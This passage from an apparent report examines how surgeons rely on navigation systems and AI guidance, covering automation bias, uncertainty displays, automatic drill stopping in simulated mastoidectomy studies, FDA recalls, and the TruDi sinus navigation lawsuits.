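But the AI uses the same flat video as the surgeon and was trained on other surgeons' readings of similar videos, so the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Scarring that makes the main duct look like the cystic duct to a surgeon may well mislead the network too, especially if its developers excluded scarred gallbladders from training. A surgeon who ignored irregularities in the anatomy may also ignore a warning from the AI, but would readily accept a label that matches what they already believe.

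As an invented example, suppose surgeons misidentify the duct at some point in 100 of 10,000 operations and normally correct themselves in half, leaving 50 uncorrected mistakes. The AI makes the same mistake in 30 of the 100, and the surgeons, reassured, correct only 20% of those. It contradicts the surgeon in the other 70, and the surgeons correct 80% of those. That leaves 24 + 14 = 38 uncorrected mistakes, 12 fewer than before. In the other 9,900 operations, where the surgeon was right, the AI is wrong in 2%, or 198. If surgeons follow it in a tenth of those, they make about 20 new mistakes, bringing the total to about 58, compared with 50 without the AI.

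In this example, the AI helps only if surgeons follow fewer than about 6% of the wrong labels that contradict their own correct reading. Nobody has measured that percentage in gallbladder surgery. Even a small percentage matters because surgeons nearly always identify the duct correctly, so the AI has far more chances to cause an error than to correct one.

Following a wrong label would usually count as automation bias, because the surgeon can normally get better evidence by clearing more tissue, asking a colleague, or injecting a dye that makes the bile ducts glow under a special camera. If the AI repeats a mistake the surgeon had already made, it has caused harm only if the surgeon would otherwise have checked again.

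I think AI is more likely to confirm a surgeon's mistake when its output implies permission to cut, such as a green zone or a message that the surgeon has achieved the critical view. Cosma and colleagues similarly advise against language that suggests permission to divide tissue. A warning is more likely to interrupt a mistake, provided that surgeons haven't learned to ignore it, and at worst it usually adds a few minutes of dissection. A system that only gives warnings would avoid explicit false confirmations, but surgeons might still treat the absence of a warning as approval, and then a hidden or unlabeled duct would lead to an omission error.

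## Which displays and alarms help surgeons catch errors?

Comparing navigation with the patient's anatomy is still the most dependable way to find out that it is wrong. Distance warnings and automatic stops protect the patient from a surgeon who drills too close to a nerve or vessel, but they rely on the same registration as the rest of the display, so they fail when the registration does. A display of uncertainty could in principle help surgeons recognize when to distrust the guidance, but the estimates researchers have tested for brain surgery match the real error poorly.

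Suppose software stops a drill or sounds a warning 2 mm short of the facial nerve, as outlined on the scan. If the registration is off by 3 mm in the wrong direction, the drill will already be 1 mm into the nerve when it stops or the warning sounds. On the opposite side of the cavity, the same error will trigger the stop or warning 3 mm too early.

| Approach | Registration right, surgeon too close | Registration 3 mm off |
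|---|---|---|
| Showing uncertainty | The surgeon can see how much room to leave | Helps only if the estimate is wide enough to include the error |
| Warning near danger | A sound or light prompts the surgeon to slow down | The warning comes 3 mm too late or too early |
| Stopping the instrument | The drill stops in time | The drill stops 3 mm too late or too early |
| Requiring a check | No direct help | Reveals the error if a suitable landmark is within reach |

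### How software estimates uncertainty

Registration uncertainty is the range of plausible positions that the software estimates for a given point. For a rigid registration with markers, the formula for target registration error (TRE) already gives the expected error at every point in the scan. This error is smallest at the center of the markers and grows outward, with points of equal error forming ellipsoids.

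Registration error is harder to estimate when the brain has changed shape. Luo, Frisken and colleagues (2019) explain in *Are Registration Uncertainty and Error Monotonically Associated?* that most methods run the registration many times and measure how much the result varies, which takes too long when surgeons need a result within minutes. Other methods look for features that don't line up, but surgery may have removed or distorted those at the edge of the tumor, where accuracy matters most.

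Luo and colleagues used a method called Gaussian process registration instead. The software finds features that appear in ultrasound scans from both before and during tumor removal, and measures how far each has moved. It then assumes that neighboring tissue moves in a similar way and fills in the rest. With a single matched feature that has moved a distance $d$ in one direction, the predicted movement at a distance $x$ from it, and the standard deviation of that prediction, are

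$$\text{movement} = k\,d, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = s\sqrt{1-k^2}, \qquad k = e^{-x^2/a}$$

where $s$ is how far tissue typically moves and $a$ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. If the feature has moved 6 mm, $s$ is 5 mm and $a$ is 400 mm², the results are:

| Distance from the matched feature | Predicted movement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 6.0 mm | 0 mm |
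| 5 mm | 5.6 mm | 1.7 mm |
| 10 mm | 4.7 mm | 3.1 mm |
| 20 mm | 2.2 mm | 4.6 mm |

### Ellipses, margins, colors and blurred edges

Software can draw these numbers as a circle or an ellipse around the instrument's tip, with the ellipse longer in the directions where the position is less certain. The surgeon has to know how likely the outline is to contain the true position. A two-dimensional ellipse drawn at one standard deviation contains it only 39% of the time, even if the model is perfect, and would have to be about two and a half times as wide to contain it 95% of the time.

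A safety margin uses the same information to move the drawn border of an anatomical structure outward. If the standard deviation of the error toward a nerve is 1 mm, moving the nerve's border out by 1.6 mm covers 95% of the possible errors in that direction.

Color maps cover the whole image and give a quick overview, but they have no agreed color scheme. In Luo and colleagues' example, red marks areas of low uncertainty, which the surgeon can trust more. Cepeda and colleagues' artificial MRI uses red for areas where the software's results disagree. A surgeon who switched from one to the other could mistake uncertain areas for reliable ones.

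A blurred boundary fades the edge of a tumor according to the probability that each point is tumor, which is often closer to what the surgeon wants to know. In *On the Ambiguity of Registration Uncertainty*, Luo, Frisken and colleagues (2018) distinguish uncertainty about where a point has moved from uncertainty about what the point is. In their invented example, the software finds nine almost equally likely positions for a point in the brain, so a conventional color map would mark the point as highly uncertain. But eight of the nine positions are inside the tumor, and the paper's figures imply a roughly 92% chance that the point is tumor. A surgeon who distrusted the tumor label because of the color might leave tumor behind.

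Surgeons can also make the opposite mistake near the edge of a tumor, where the software may locate a point to within 1 mm without establishing which side of the edge it is on. In real brain scans, Luo and colleagues found that one point had a more certain position than another but a less certain tissue type. A blurred boundary avoids both mistakes, though it isn't always more accurate. At some points in their tests, the single most likely position gave a better answer than all the possible positions combined.

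### How well does uncertainty match error?

An uncertainty map could stop surgeons from discarding good guidance. A surgeon who sees a mismatch in one place may reasonably ignore the whole registration, but the map could show which areas are still reliable. This works only if the areas it marks as low in uncertainty have small errors.

In their 2019 paper, Luo and colleagues tested this with 23 pairs of ultrasound scans from patients with brain tumors, using landmarks that the software had not used for the registration. The average rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.29 for landmarks marked by people and 0.40 for landmarks found by software. The correlation was consistently low for larger patches of the image, although the researchers had to judge error there by how different the images looked, which is a poor measure after a tumor has been removed. They concluded that using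 this estimate in practice may not be feasible.

The table above shows part of the reason. The standard deviation depends on the distance to the nearest matched feature, so a point far from any feature looks uncertain even if the tissue there has barely moved.

*A survey on deep learning in medical image registration* (2023) cites a more encouraging result from Risholm and colleagues, who found higher registration uncertainty where surgeons had removed a brain tumor. But surgeons already know that the scan is unreliable there, so a map that separates reliable areas from unreliable ones elsewhere would be more useful to them.

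Newer methods may do better. *Recursive Uncertainty-Gated Image Registration for Learning-based Algorithms* (2026) compared the most uncertain fifth of each image with the fifth that had the largest errors. The typical overlap was 51% in one set of heart images and 61% in another, against 20% by chance. Uncertainty was therefore related to error, but about 40% to 50% of the worst-aligned pixels were outside the area that a surgeon would see as most uncertain. The overlap rose to 80% and 89% when the researchers allowed a discrepancy of three pixels, which would also raise the overlap expected by chance. The study's heart images also contain nothing comparable to the cavity left when a surgeon removes brain tissue.

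*The Impact of Machine Learning on 2D/3D Registration for Image-guided Interventions* (2021) found only one earlier attempt to estimate the size of the error in matching CT scans to X-rays. The verification methods it reviewed sorted matches into categories such as pass and fail, so surgeons can't use the results to judge how much safety margin to leave.

### Calibration

A correlation measures whether the software ranks points correctly, but not whether the numbers it gives are right. An estimate is calibrated if errors occur as often as it predicts. If calibrated software gives a 95% limit for each of 1,000 points, about 950 of the errors should be within their limits. If the software gives a standard deviation of 1 mm but the true value is 2 mm, its 95% limits will contain only about 67% of the errors along any one axis.

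Good calibration on average can still hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 test points are far from the tumor and 100 are at its edge:

| Location | Points | Within the stated 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the tumor | 900 | 882 (98%) |
| At the tumor's edge | 100 | 68 (68%) |
| All points | 1,000 | 950 (95%) |

The software looks perfectly calibrated, but a surgeon at the tumor's edge would encounter errors beyond the limit about six times as often as predicted. Developers should therefore report calibration separately for the places where surgeons cut. Calibration alone isn't enough, because software that gave every patient the same average risk of a large error would be calibrated but wouldn't help surgeons decide which patients' displays to distrust.

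Even a calibrated and informative estimate helps only if it changes what surgeons do, and neither of Luo and colleagues' papers measured whether it did. A useful user study would record whether surgeons stopped cutting, left a wider margin or made another check, and whether those decisions were right. Asking surgeons which display they prefer is a poor substitute. In Gu and colleagues' headset experiment, people did better than chance only with the heatmap, but only one person in 12 preferred it.

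### Faults outside the model

The formula for the standard deviation in Gaussian process registration doesn't contain $d$, the movement that the software measured. If the software matches the wrong feature and records a movement of 12 mm instead of 6 mm, every predicted movement in the table doubles, but every standard deviation stays the same. The map will show the least uncertainty right beside the mistake. A program could use the measured movements to adjust $s$ and $a$, which would help when several features disagree, but one plausible mismatch would probably go unnoticed.

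An uncertainty estimate covers only the types of error its developers included. The uncertainty map would not change if the reference frame were knocked, the wrong vessel were outlined or another patient's scan were used.

*StraightTrack* (Zhang, Killeen and colleagues, 2024) describes a fault of this kind in pelvic surgery. The surgeon drills a thin wire into the bone while the navigation system tracks the drill and displays the wire's path as if the wire were straight. But the wire can bend in tough tissue or skid on hard bone. The tracking may then be accurate to a fraction of a millimeter while the displayed path is wrong by much more.

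Zhang and colleagues removed the fault instead of estimating it. They put the wire through a rigid steel sleeve that grips the bone, and tracked the sleeve. Two experienced surgeons testing this on models placed wires an average of 5.3 mm and 2.9° from the ideal path, compared with more than 12 mm and 4.1° for similar methods. The system also turns the guidance off whenever it loses track of the tool or the patient. This interrupts surgeons but keeps them from following guidance that may be wrong.

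A similar approach could detect a knocked frame. If the camera tracked a second reference fixed to the same bone, the software could raise an alarm whenever the distance between the two references changed.

### A drill that stops itself

Researchers in Berlin and Leipzig, several of whom had worked on the German survey of surgeons, tested automatic stopping in a simulated mastoidectomy, an operation to drill infected bone out from behind the ear. The surgeon works close to the facial nerve, the covering of the brain and the sigmoid sinus, a large vein. The system tracked the drill and cut its power at a border that one of the researchers had marked on the scan. Luz, Mueller and colleagues first reported the experiment in 2010, and the group published a fuller account in 2011.

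The participants were 17 advanced medical students and new graduates who had never done a mastoidectomy. The researchers excluded three because of technical problems or because they took more than three hours. The other 14 practiced twice by hand, then operated once with the system and once without it, with the order balanced across participants. They worked on an artificial skull with sensors in most of the structures at risk. In the test operations, the sigmoid sinus was in an unusual, more exposed position. Participants also had to press a pedal whenever they heard a tone, to measure how much attention they had to spare. Partway through, the researchers stopped them and asked about the anatomy and their progress.

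In *Einfluss einer Navigated Control-Unterstützung auf die Qualität des Operationsergebnisses*, Luz, Manzey and colleagues (2012) later measured the drilled bones with a laser and compared them with the one an experienced surgeon had judged best.

| Measure | By hand | With automatic stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with an injury | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Time | 64 min | 100 min |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 9.3 | 13.5 |
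| Frustration (0 to 20) | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| Time to respond to the tone | 1,039 ms | 1,151 ms |
| Anatomy questions right, out of 3 | 1.64 | 1.0 |
| Bone removed in excess | 1,793 mm³ | 464 mm³ |
| Bone left that should have gone | 449 mm³ | 688 mm³ |

All three injuries were to the sigmoid sinus and would have had severe consequences in a real patient. The difference between three injuries without the system and none with it could still be chance (p = 0.25 by an exact test that pairs each person's two operations). Better evidence for protection is that excess bone fell by about three-quarters with the system and an expert rated the risk of complications lower. The expert rated the overall quality of the results about the same. Participants' heart rates rose less with the system, even though they found the work more frustrating.

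The laser comparison slightly favors the system, because the reference bone was one a participant had drilled with automatic stopping. That bone apparently stayed in the analysis, where it would match itself perfectly. Leaving it out would raise the averages for automatic stopping by only about 8%.

Participants with the system knew less about the patient's anatomy, especially the positions of the sigmoid sinus and the covering of the brain. Knowledge of anatomy was one of four measures of awareness, and the difference was significant only in a one-sided test. Participants estimated their distance from dangerous structures equally well with and without the system. If the finding is real, it is worrying, because a surgeon who doesn't know where the sigmoid sinus is can't tell that the border on the scan is in the wrong place.

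### What false stops did

Many of the stops happened because something blocked the camera's view of the drill, not because of the border. Participants couldn't tell the two kinds of stop apart without looking up from the microscope at the navigation display. The researchers blame these false alarms for much of the extra time and frustration.

False stops may also have harmed the result. Participants left behind about 50% more of the bone they should have removed, which in a patient would raise the risk of another infection. Luz and colleagues suspect that some participants mistook a false stop for the border and quit drilling there too early. If so, this was automation bias, because the display showed the true reason for the stop. Nobody recorded what participants believed at each stop, so this remains the researchers' interpretation.

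Luz and colleagues argue that the system was still beneficial overall, because it prevented 1,329 mm³ of excess drilling and left only 239 mm³ more bone behind. However, these volumes aren't comparable, because removing extra bone may do the patient little harm, while drilling away one cubic millimeter in the wrong place can cut a nerve.

A drill should give one signal when the camera loses track of it and a different one when it reaches a border. The 2011 paper suggests a less drastic response near the border too, such as slowing the drill or sounding an alarm.

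### Training, experienced surgeons and warnings

The group then tested whether learning with automatic stopping would leave students dependent on it. Ten medical students practiced five mastoidectomies by hand and 11 practiced five with the system. All 21 operated by hand before and after this training. Three operations before training included an injury, and none did afterward. Both groups became faster and knew more about the anatomy, and training with the system made no significant difference to what they learned.

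The study had too few students to provide strong evidence that the groups did not differ. The difference in how much their drilling quality improved was not small, though it was not statistically significant (p just under 0.10). The students could also see the bone directly and compare it with the guidance, which might protect their skills better than working through an endoscope would.

In 2013, seven experienced surgeons did the simulated operation with and without automatic stopping. With it, their results were better and their bodies showed less strain, but they took longer and reported a higher workload. Automatic stopping therefore helped experienced surgeons as well as beginners.

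In a 2015 study of 18 surgeons, the group compared automatic stopping, distance warnings and no guidance. A distance warning alerts the surgeon but leaves the drill running. Some systems give the warning by sound, like a parking sensor that beeps faster as the car gets closer, so the surgeon doesn't have to look away. The warnings had the same benefits as automatic stopping but affected operating time, workload and awareness of the situation less.

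This agrees with the group's later literature review, *Impact of image-guided surgery on surgeons' performance* (Luz, Strauss and Manzey, 2017). The review found safety benefits both for systems that only inform the surgeon and for those that intervene, but longer operations and more workload only for those that intervene. However, the surgeons in the German survey had reported more mental demand and time pressure even with simple pointers, which only inform.

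Other groups have tested distance warnings on cadavers. Voormolen, Diederen and van Stralen (2017), in *Benchmarking Distance Control and Virtual Drilling for Lateral Skull Base Surgery*, describe a system that gives visible and audible warnings when the drill enters a protective zone around a structure. In *Distance control and virtual drilling improves anatomical orientation during anterior petrosectomy*, five expert surgeons from three hospitals did ten skull base operations, some with a related system and some without. As the title indicates, the system improved their orientation, but five surgeons are far too few to show an effect on injuries.

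### Nobody moved the border

The Berlin and Leipzig experiments compared working guidance with other working guidance or with none, and no condition used a deliberately wrong registration. The results therefore show the value of working protection, but they can't show whether surgeons notice when it fails.

The ranking of warnings and stops could change if the registration were wrong. A surgeon who hears a warning still decides when to stop and may look more closely at the bone. A surgeon whose drill has always stopped in time may come to assume that it is safe to continue whenever the drill is running, and would then make an omission error if the border were misplaced. But a stop that comes visibly too early is hard to ignore and might expose the fault sooner than a beep would. Repeating the 2015 comparison with the border moved by 3 mm in a few of the operations would test this.

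### How many false alarms are too many?

False alarms are hard to avoid when the problem is rare. Suppose navigation is wrong in 2% of operations, and an alarm detects 90% of these cases but also sounds in 5% of the others. In 10,000 operations, the alarm will sound correctly 180 times and falsely 490 times, so it will be right only 27% of the time. The alarm could still be worthwhile if surgeons respond to it with a one-minute landmark check. If they have to abandon the guidance whenever it sounds, they will soon learn to ignore it, which is the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley described.

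Distance warnings also sound when an operation is going well, because surgeons often have to work close to the structures being protected. In a mastoidectomy, the surgeon deliberately exposes the sigmoid sinus and the facial nerve to be sure of where they are. A smaller protective zone produces fewer warnings, but the zone must be large enough to allow for registration error. One team tested a drill with distance warnings in an operating room and measured an average target registration error of 1.3 mm and a maximum of 3.0 mm. A 1 mm zone would therefore often be too small to protect the nerve, while a 3 mm zone would trigger warnings throughout the most delicate part of the work.

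### Required landmark checks and timed prompts

Surgeons already use landmark checks in real operations, and the checks find errors, as in Bopp's series. But such a series has no comparison group, so it can't show whether requiring the check prevents injuries.

Surgeons may skip optional checks because the checks rarely find a fault. In a hypothetical example, navigation is wrong in 2% of operations, and a surgeon does 50 navigated operations a year with five one-minute checks in each. The surgeon would spend about four hours a year making 250 checks and find one fault. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend to avoid a serious injury, but the surgeon could easily conclude that the checks are a waste of time. Making them part of the routine removes the need to decide each time.

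The idea of timed prompts comes from checklists in aviation and other fields, and the evidence for them in navigated surgery is indirect. Stieglitz measured losses of accuracy after draping, attaching skin retractors and opening the skull, so prompts after these steps should help surgeons find more errors than prompts at fixed intervals. Slow drift also justifies a prompt after a long period without a check, and another before any step that the surgeon can't undo.

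The software could ask the surgeon to touch a chosen landmark, then display the measured distance and the time since the last check. That distance would be more useful to leave on the screen than the fiducial registration error (FRE). Many surgeons will dismiss the prompt if they can do so with one click. Locking the guidance until the surgeon completes the check would prevent this, but it could be dangerous during heavy bleeding, so the system would need an override that records its use.

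### Committing to a judgment first

Another way to keep surgeons checking the software's guidance is to hide it until they have made their own judgment. A surgeon might point to where the nerve should be before seeing where the software has drawn it. Researchers in other fields use this method to stop people from simply adopting a computer's answer.

Two designs in surgery come close to having surgeons commit to a judgment before they see the guidance. Endo's participants drew the bile ducts before they saw the AI's labels. In one spinal method, surgeons place screws freehand and use navigation only to correct them, so they commit to a position before consulting the guidance. Neither compared this order with showing the guidance from the start, so the benefit of committing first is still unproven in surgery.

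The method also depends on the surgeon's judgment being accurate enough to check against the display. When the 14 novices ranked their distances from the dangerous structures, the correlation with the true ranking was only about 0.5. Five practice sessions did not significantly improve this skill in the second experiment. When a beginner disagrees with the display, the beginner is usually wrong. An expert's disagreement is much better evidence of a fault, provided that the expert didn't form the judgment by watching the same display.

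### Training with deliberate failures

Pilots and plant operators practice with simulated equipment failures, and surgeons could do the same. Partway through an operation on a model, an instructor could shift the display by a few millimeters without warning and see whether the trainee notices. The surgical experiments described here did not test this. The students who trained with automatic stopping had a lesson about false stops beforehand, but nobody deliberately gave them a misplaced border. Over their five sessions, they may have learned to assume that the border was always in the right place.

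Practice with system failures may work better than a lecture. In the trial that Sánchez cites, wrong AI advice misled physicians even after training in AI literacy. Ordinary practice with a reliable system does not remove complacency either. A trainee who has drilled into a model nerve while the screen showed a safe distance has a reason to touch the landmark to check the display next time.

The training would have to include many operations with correct guidance. Otherwise trainees would learn to expect a fault every time, and might reject good guidance in a real patient. It should also teach them how to decide, after noticing a fault, whether to register again, ask for a new scan or finish without navigation.

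## What do recalls and injury reports show?

Recalls and injury reports show that surgical guidance has failed in real operations, and sometimes how it failed. They don't give a failure rate because they leave out operations that went well. They also rarely include what the surgeon could see at the time, so they are poor evidence about automation bias.

### Who files a report, and what a recall is

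An adverse event report notifies a regulator that a device was involved in a malfunction or injury. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects these reports in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while surgeons and patients can report voluntarily.

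A report does not establish cause. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) summarizes the FDA's cautions that reports often lack detail, that redactions protect trade secrets, and that several reports may describe the same incident.

Nor can anyone work out an injury rate from the number of reports, which depends on three things:

$$R = N \times p \times q$$

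Here $R$ is the number of reports, $N$ the number of operations, $p$ the share of operations in which something reportable happens, and $q$ the share of those events that someone reports. The database contains only $R$. Five reports could come from 10,000 operations if 1% go wrong and people report one event in 20, or from 50,000 operations if 0.02% go wrong and people report half. Operations would go wrong 50 times as often in the first case as in the second.

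A recall is a manufacturer's action to correct or remove a product that breaks the FDA's rules. A recalled navigation system may stay in use at the hospital, with the recall consisting of a letter with new instructions. Class I recalls, the most serious type, are for devices that may cause serious injury or death, according to FDA's *Unintended Heating Associated with the Monteris Medical NeuroBlate Probe* (2018), a warning about a brain probe.

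The number of recalls doesn't measure how often patients are injured either. One recall can cover thousands of systems that have never hurt anyone, and a manufacturer that looks hard for faults may issue more recalls than a careless one. Recalls also miss much of what goes wrong in navigation, because manufacturers don't recall a system for errors that arise when an assistant leans on the reference frame or the brain sags after the surgeon opens the dura.

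### The FDA's two notices of 2017

The FDA's May 2, 2017 letter to health care providers, *The Use of Non-Medtronic Devices with Medtronic's NavLock Tracker*, concerns injuries in operations where surgeons had attached other companies' instruments to the tracker. The NavLock Tracker is an accessory that lets Medtronic's StealthStation track instruments during spinal fusion. The camera detects the tracker, not the instrument's tip, so the software needs the exact distance between them to locate the tip. If an instrument is 3 mm longer than the length used by the software, its tip will be 3 mm deeper than the screen shows.

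The FDA had identified 196 reports involving the tracker between January 2013 and March 2017, according to ORTHOWORLD, a trade publication. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reproduced the FDA's breakdown:

| Type of report | All reports | Mentions another company's instrument | Does not mention one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Serious injury | 34 | 11 | 23 |
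| Malfunction | 160 | 15 | 145 |
| Total | 196 | 28 | 168 |

Deaths and serious injuries make up 46% of the reports that mention another company's instrument and 14% of the rest. People may be more likely to write down who made the instrument when a patient has been badly hurt, which could explain the difference without the instruments being at fault. The FDA said it could not tell whether the instruments had contributed to the events, or how much. Both deaths followed operations with instruments that the agency had not cleared for use with the tracker or the StealthStation.

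Orthopedics This Week reported that most of the injuries came from misplaced screws, regardless of who made the instrument. Some of these patients may have been injured by the same kinds of error that surgeons found in the spinal case series, such as a shifted frame or a slipped drill.

The 160 malfunctions (82% of reports) also don't show that surgeons caught the problem. Someone has to notice a malfunction to report it, so the table leaves out errors that nobody noticed and that did no harm.

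The FDA told surgeons not to use instruments that it had not cleared for the tracker, so they could still use other companies' cleared products. Medtronic told them to use only Medtronic instruments, which is simpler to follow but also protects the company's sales. Medtronic's new warning mentioned serious injury or death, whereas the old one had said only that unapproved instruments "could compromise accuracy and safety". Health Canada's *Navlock Tracker* (2017) lists the same problem as a Type II recall, the middle of Canada's three levels.

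Six weeks later the FDA issued a broader warning, *Navigational Accuracy Errors Associated with Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017). It was a safety communication, although at least one website reposted it under the heading "Class 1 Recall". "Frameless stereotaxic" is an older name for image-guided navigation that doesn't need a rigid frame around the head to aim the instrument. The FDA said that navigation errors had led to deaths, serious injuries, and operations that surgeons had to prolong or abandon. It believed that many factors contributed and that no particular system carried more risk than the others.

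Reports alone could hardly support that last claim, because to compare two systems, the FDA would also need to know how many operations surgeons did with each and how readily users reported problems. The claim is better read as meaning that no system stood out.

### Software, hardware, registration or use?

Two later Medtronic notices describe more specific faults. In August 2019, the company wrote to hospitals that used the StealthStation for deep brain stimulation, in which a surgeon places electrodes in small targets deep in the brain. The problem was in automatic registration to a scan taken in the operating room. If the patient moves at the wrong moment and nobody notices, the software stores an incorrect alignment. FDA (2020) attributes the inaccuracies behind the recall to undetected patient motion.

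The other notice, from Medtronic (2021), concerns the biopsy depth gauge in the StealthStation's cranial software, a graphic that shows the surgeon how far a needle is from its target. Medtronic told surgeons to confirm that the graphic matched both the distance shown as a number and the crosshairs that mark the instrument's tip. A surgeon who watched only the graphic could make a clear commission error, pushing the needle too far while the correct distance was on the same screen.

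| Notice | Source of the error | Type of cause | Instruction to surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| NavLock Tracker, 2017 | An instrument that the tracker was not designed for | Hardware and use | Avoid instruments not cleared for the tracker |
| Automatic registration, 2019 | Patient movement that nobody noticed | Registration | Check accuracy before navigating |
| Biopsy depth gauge, 2021 | A graphic that might not match the other readings | Software | Compare the readings and use a mechanical stop |

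The categories in the third column depend partly on who assigns them. An engineer might call the patient's movement a registration error, while a manufacturer might call it a use error because the team should have kept the head still. A surgeon might call it a design error because the software accepted the scan without detecting the movement. Medtronic responded with new label instructions and training, which mainly change what the surgical team does. The FDA notice also includes an instruction for surgeons to weigh automatic registration against registration with markers.

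Reports of software faults are probably incomplete too. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's list of products with AI. Only about 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Many of the rest may also involve software faults, because a surgeon who sees the pointer in the wrong place usually can't tell whether the code, the registration or the frame is responsible.

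### The TruDi sinus navigation system

TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery, which takes place close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi in 2021, after selling it for about three years. Reuters found that the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

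Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and in another case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after injuries to a major artery.

Acclarent said that the AI identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated "the shortest, valid path between two points" that the surgeon had chosen. This is route planning, whereas the instrument's position on the screen normally depends on tracking and registration, which TruDi already did before 2021. From this description, the AI is not an obvious cause of position errors. It could still have contributed to them, for example if the update changed other parts of the software, or if surgeons trusted the display more once it drew a route for them.

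Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year, and 100 reports in just over four years is about 24 a year. Reports therefore became about nine times as frequent. In the formula above, $N \times p \times q$ rose ninefold, but the cause could be any of the three:

| Growth in operations | Growth in the share of events reported | Change in events per operation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9 times as many |
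| 3 times | None | 3 times as many |
| 3 times | 3 times | No change |
| 6 times | 3 times | Half as many |

Use probably grew, since the earlier period covers the product's first years and part of the pandemic, when hospitals postponed many operations. People may also have reported more readily after the lawsuits began, or after Integra LifeSciences bought Acclarent in 2024. But the rate stayed the same only if growth in use and reporting explains the whole ninefold rise, and nobody has published the figures needed to check.

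The injury figures are even weaker evidence. Reported injuries rose from one in three years to ten in four years, about a sevenfold increase in the yearly rate. But because the first period had only one injury, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no change to a more than 300-fold increase. Sales figures and a comparison with sinus navigation systems that did not add AI would help show whether AI contributed to the rise. If reports on those systems rose just as steeply over the same years, AI would be an unlikely explanation.

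### Two strokes and two lawsuits

Erin Ralph had a balloon sinuplasty in Fort Worth in June 2022. In this operation, the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery. A blood clot formed and she had a stroke. Donna Fernihough had the same operation in May 2023. Her suit alleges that a carotid artery "blew" during the operation and that she had a stroke the same day.

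Fernihough's suit also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations in either suit. Even if the 80% figure is right, it could refer to labeling anatomy correctly rather than to the pointer's error in millimeters.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Integra says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. It says the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation in which something went wrong. Both suits were still under way when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026.

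The one appeals court ruling in Ralph's dispute was about procedure. Before suing, she asked a Texas court to make Acclarent answer questions and hand over documents so she could find out whether the device was defective. According to Bishop's *AI Litigation Update*, she alleged a defect in the AI component. The trial court agreed, but the Texas Court of Appeals, in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2024), told it to reverse that order. Her lawyers had worried about the deadline for suing, which eDiscovery Today's *Mandamus Relief Granted for Presuit Deposition and Production Order* (2024) gives as June 21, two weeks after the ruling.

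Yeary (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend manufacturers, reports that Ralph had already obtained evidence from the surgeon and from the company that monitored her nerves during the operation. That evidence was "inconclusive" about the cause of her injury. Acclarent had offered a sworn statement naming the AI's supplier and saying whether the FDA had approved the AI component, but Ralph wanted to question a witness. The court found that she had not justified the burden this would place on Acclarent. It did not decide whether the AI was defective.

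The same surgeon did both operations. He had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. His lawyer told Reuters that he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation. Because both operations also used the same navigation system, its effect can't be separated from the surgeon's or from that of anything else the cases had in common.

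Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If this is true, the surgeon did not knowingly trust the screen over conflicting evidence. He might still have missed a landmark that would have revealed the error, which would be automation bias, or there might have been no useful landmark within reach. A court order keeps the records confidential, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

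### Recalls of AI devices in general

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether AI devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. According to MedTech Dive, the study found that 60 (6.3%) of 950 AI devices authorized by the FDA by November 2024 were linked to 182 recalls, and that devices without clinical validation had more recalls. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delay or loss of function.

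About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, but almost 94% of the devices had no recall. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the numbers.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports a lower count, with recalls for 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) at a median of 1.2 years after authorization. Most of these involved radiology devices, so surgical guidance probably accounts for a small part of the recalls in either count. A program that measures the heart on a scan can fail in ways that have little bearing on a pointer used in the operating room.

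The link between recalls and a lack of clinical validation is plausible. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is similar to one already on sale and usually doesn't have to test it prospectively on patients. Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices (30%) had reported clinical studies, whereas *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* cites a figure of about half for AI devices overall. But companies may run more studies on kinds of device that are less prone to recalls for other reasons.

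Clinical studies might not reveal the faults described in the Medtronic notices, either. If patients moved at the wrong moment during automatic registration in 1% of operations, a trial with 100 patients would have a 37% chance of including no such case. Even if a case did occur, the researchers would have to notice it.

### "Visually confirm accuracy"

Manufacturers often respond to a fault by telling the surgeon to check for it. The instructions for the biopsy gauge say to "visually confirm accuracy before proceeding with navigation" and to stop using the system if it "seems inaccurate" and the surgeon can't restore its accuracy. The deep brain stimulation notice says to check accuracy after automatic registration.

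This is sensible advice, but telling surgeons to stop when the display seems inaccurate works only if they can recognize the inaccuracy, and people in the Johns Hopkins experiments often couldn't. A warning label won't help much unless it gives surgeons a better way to check the display.

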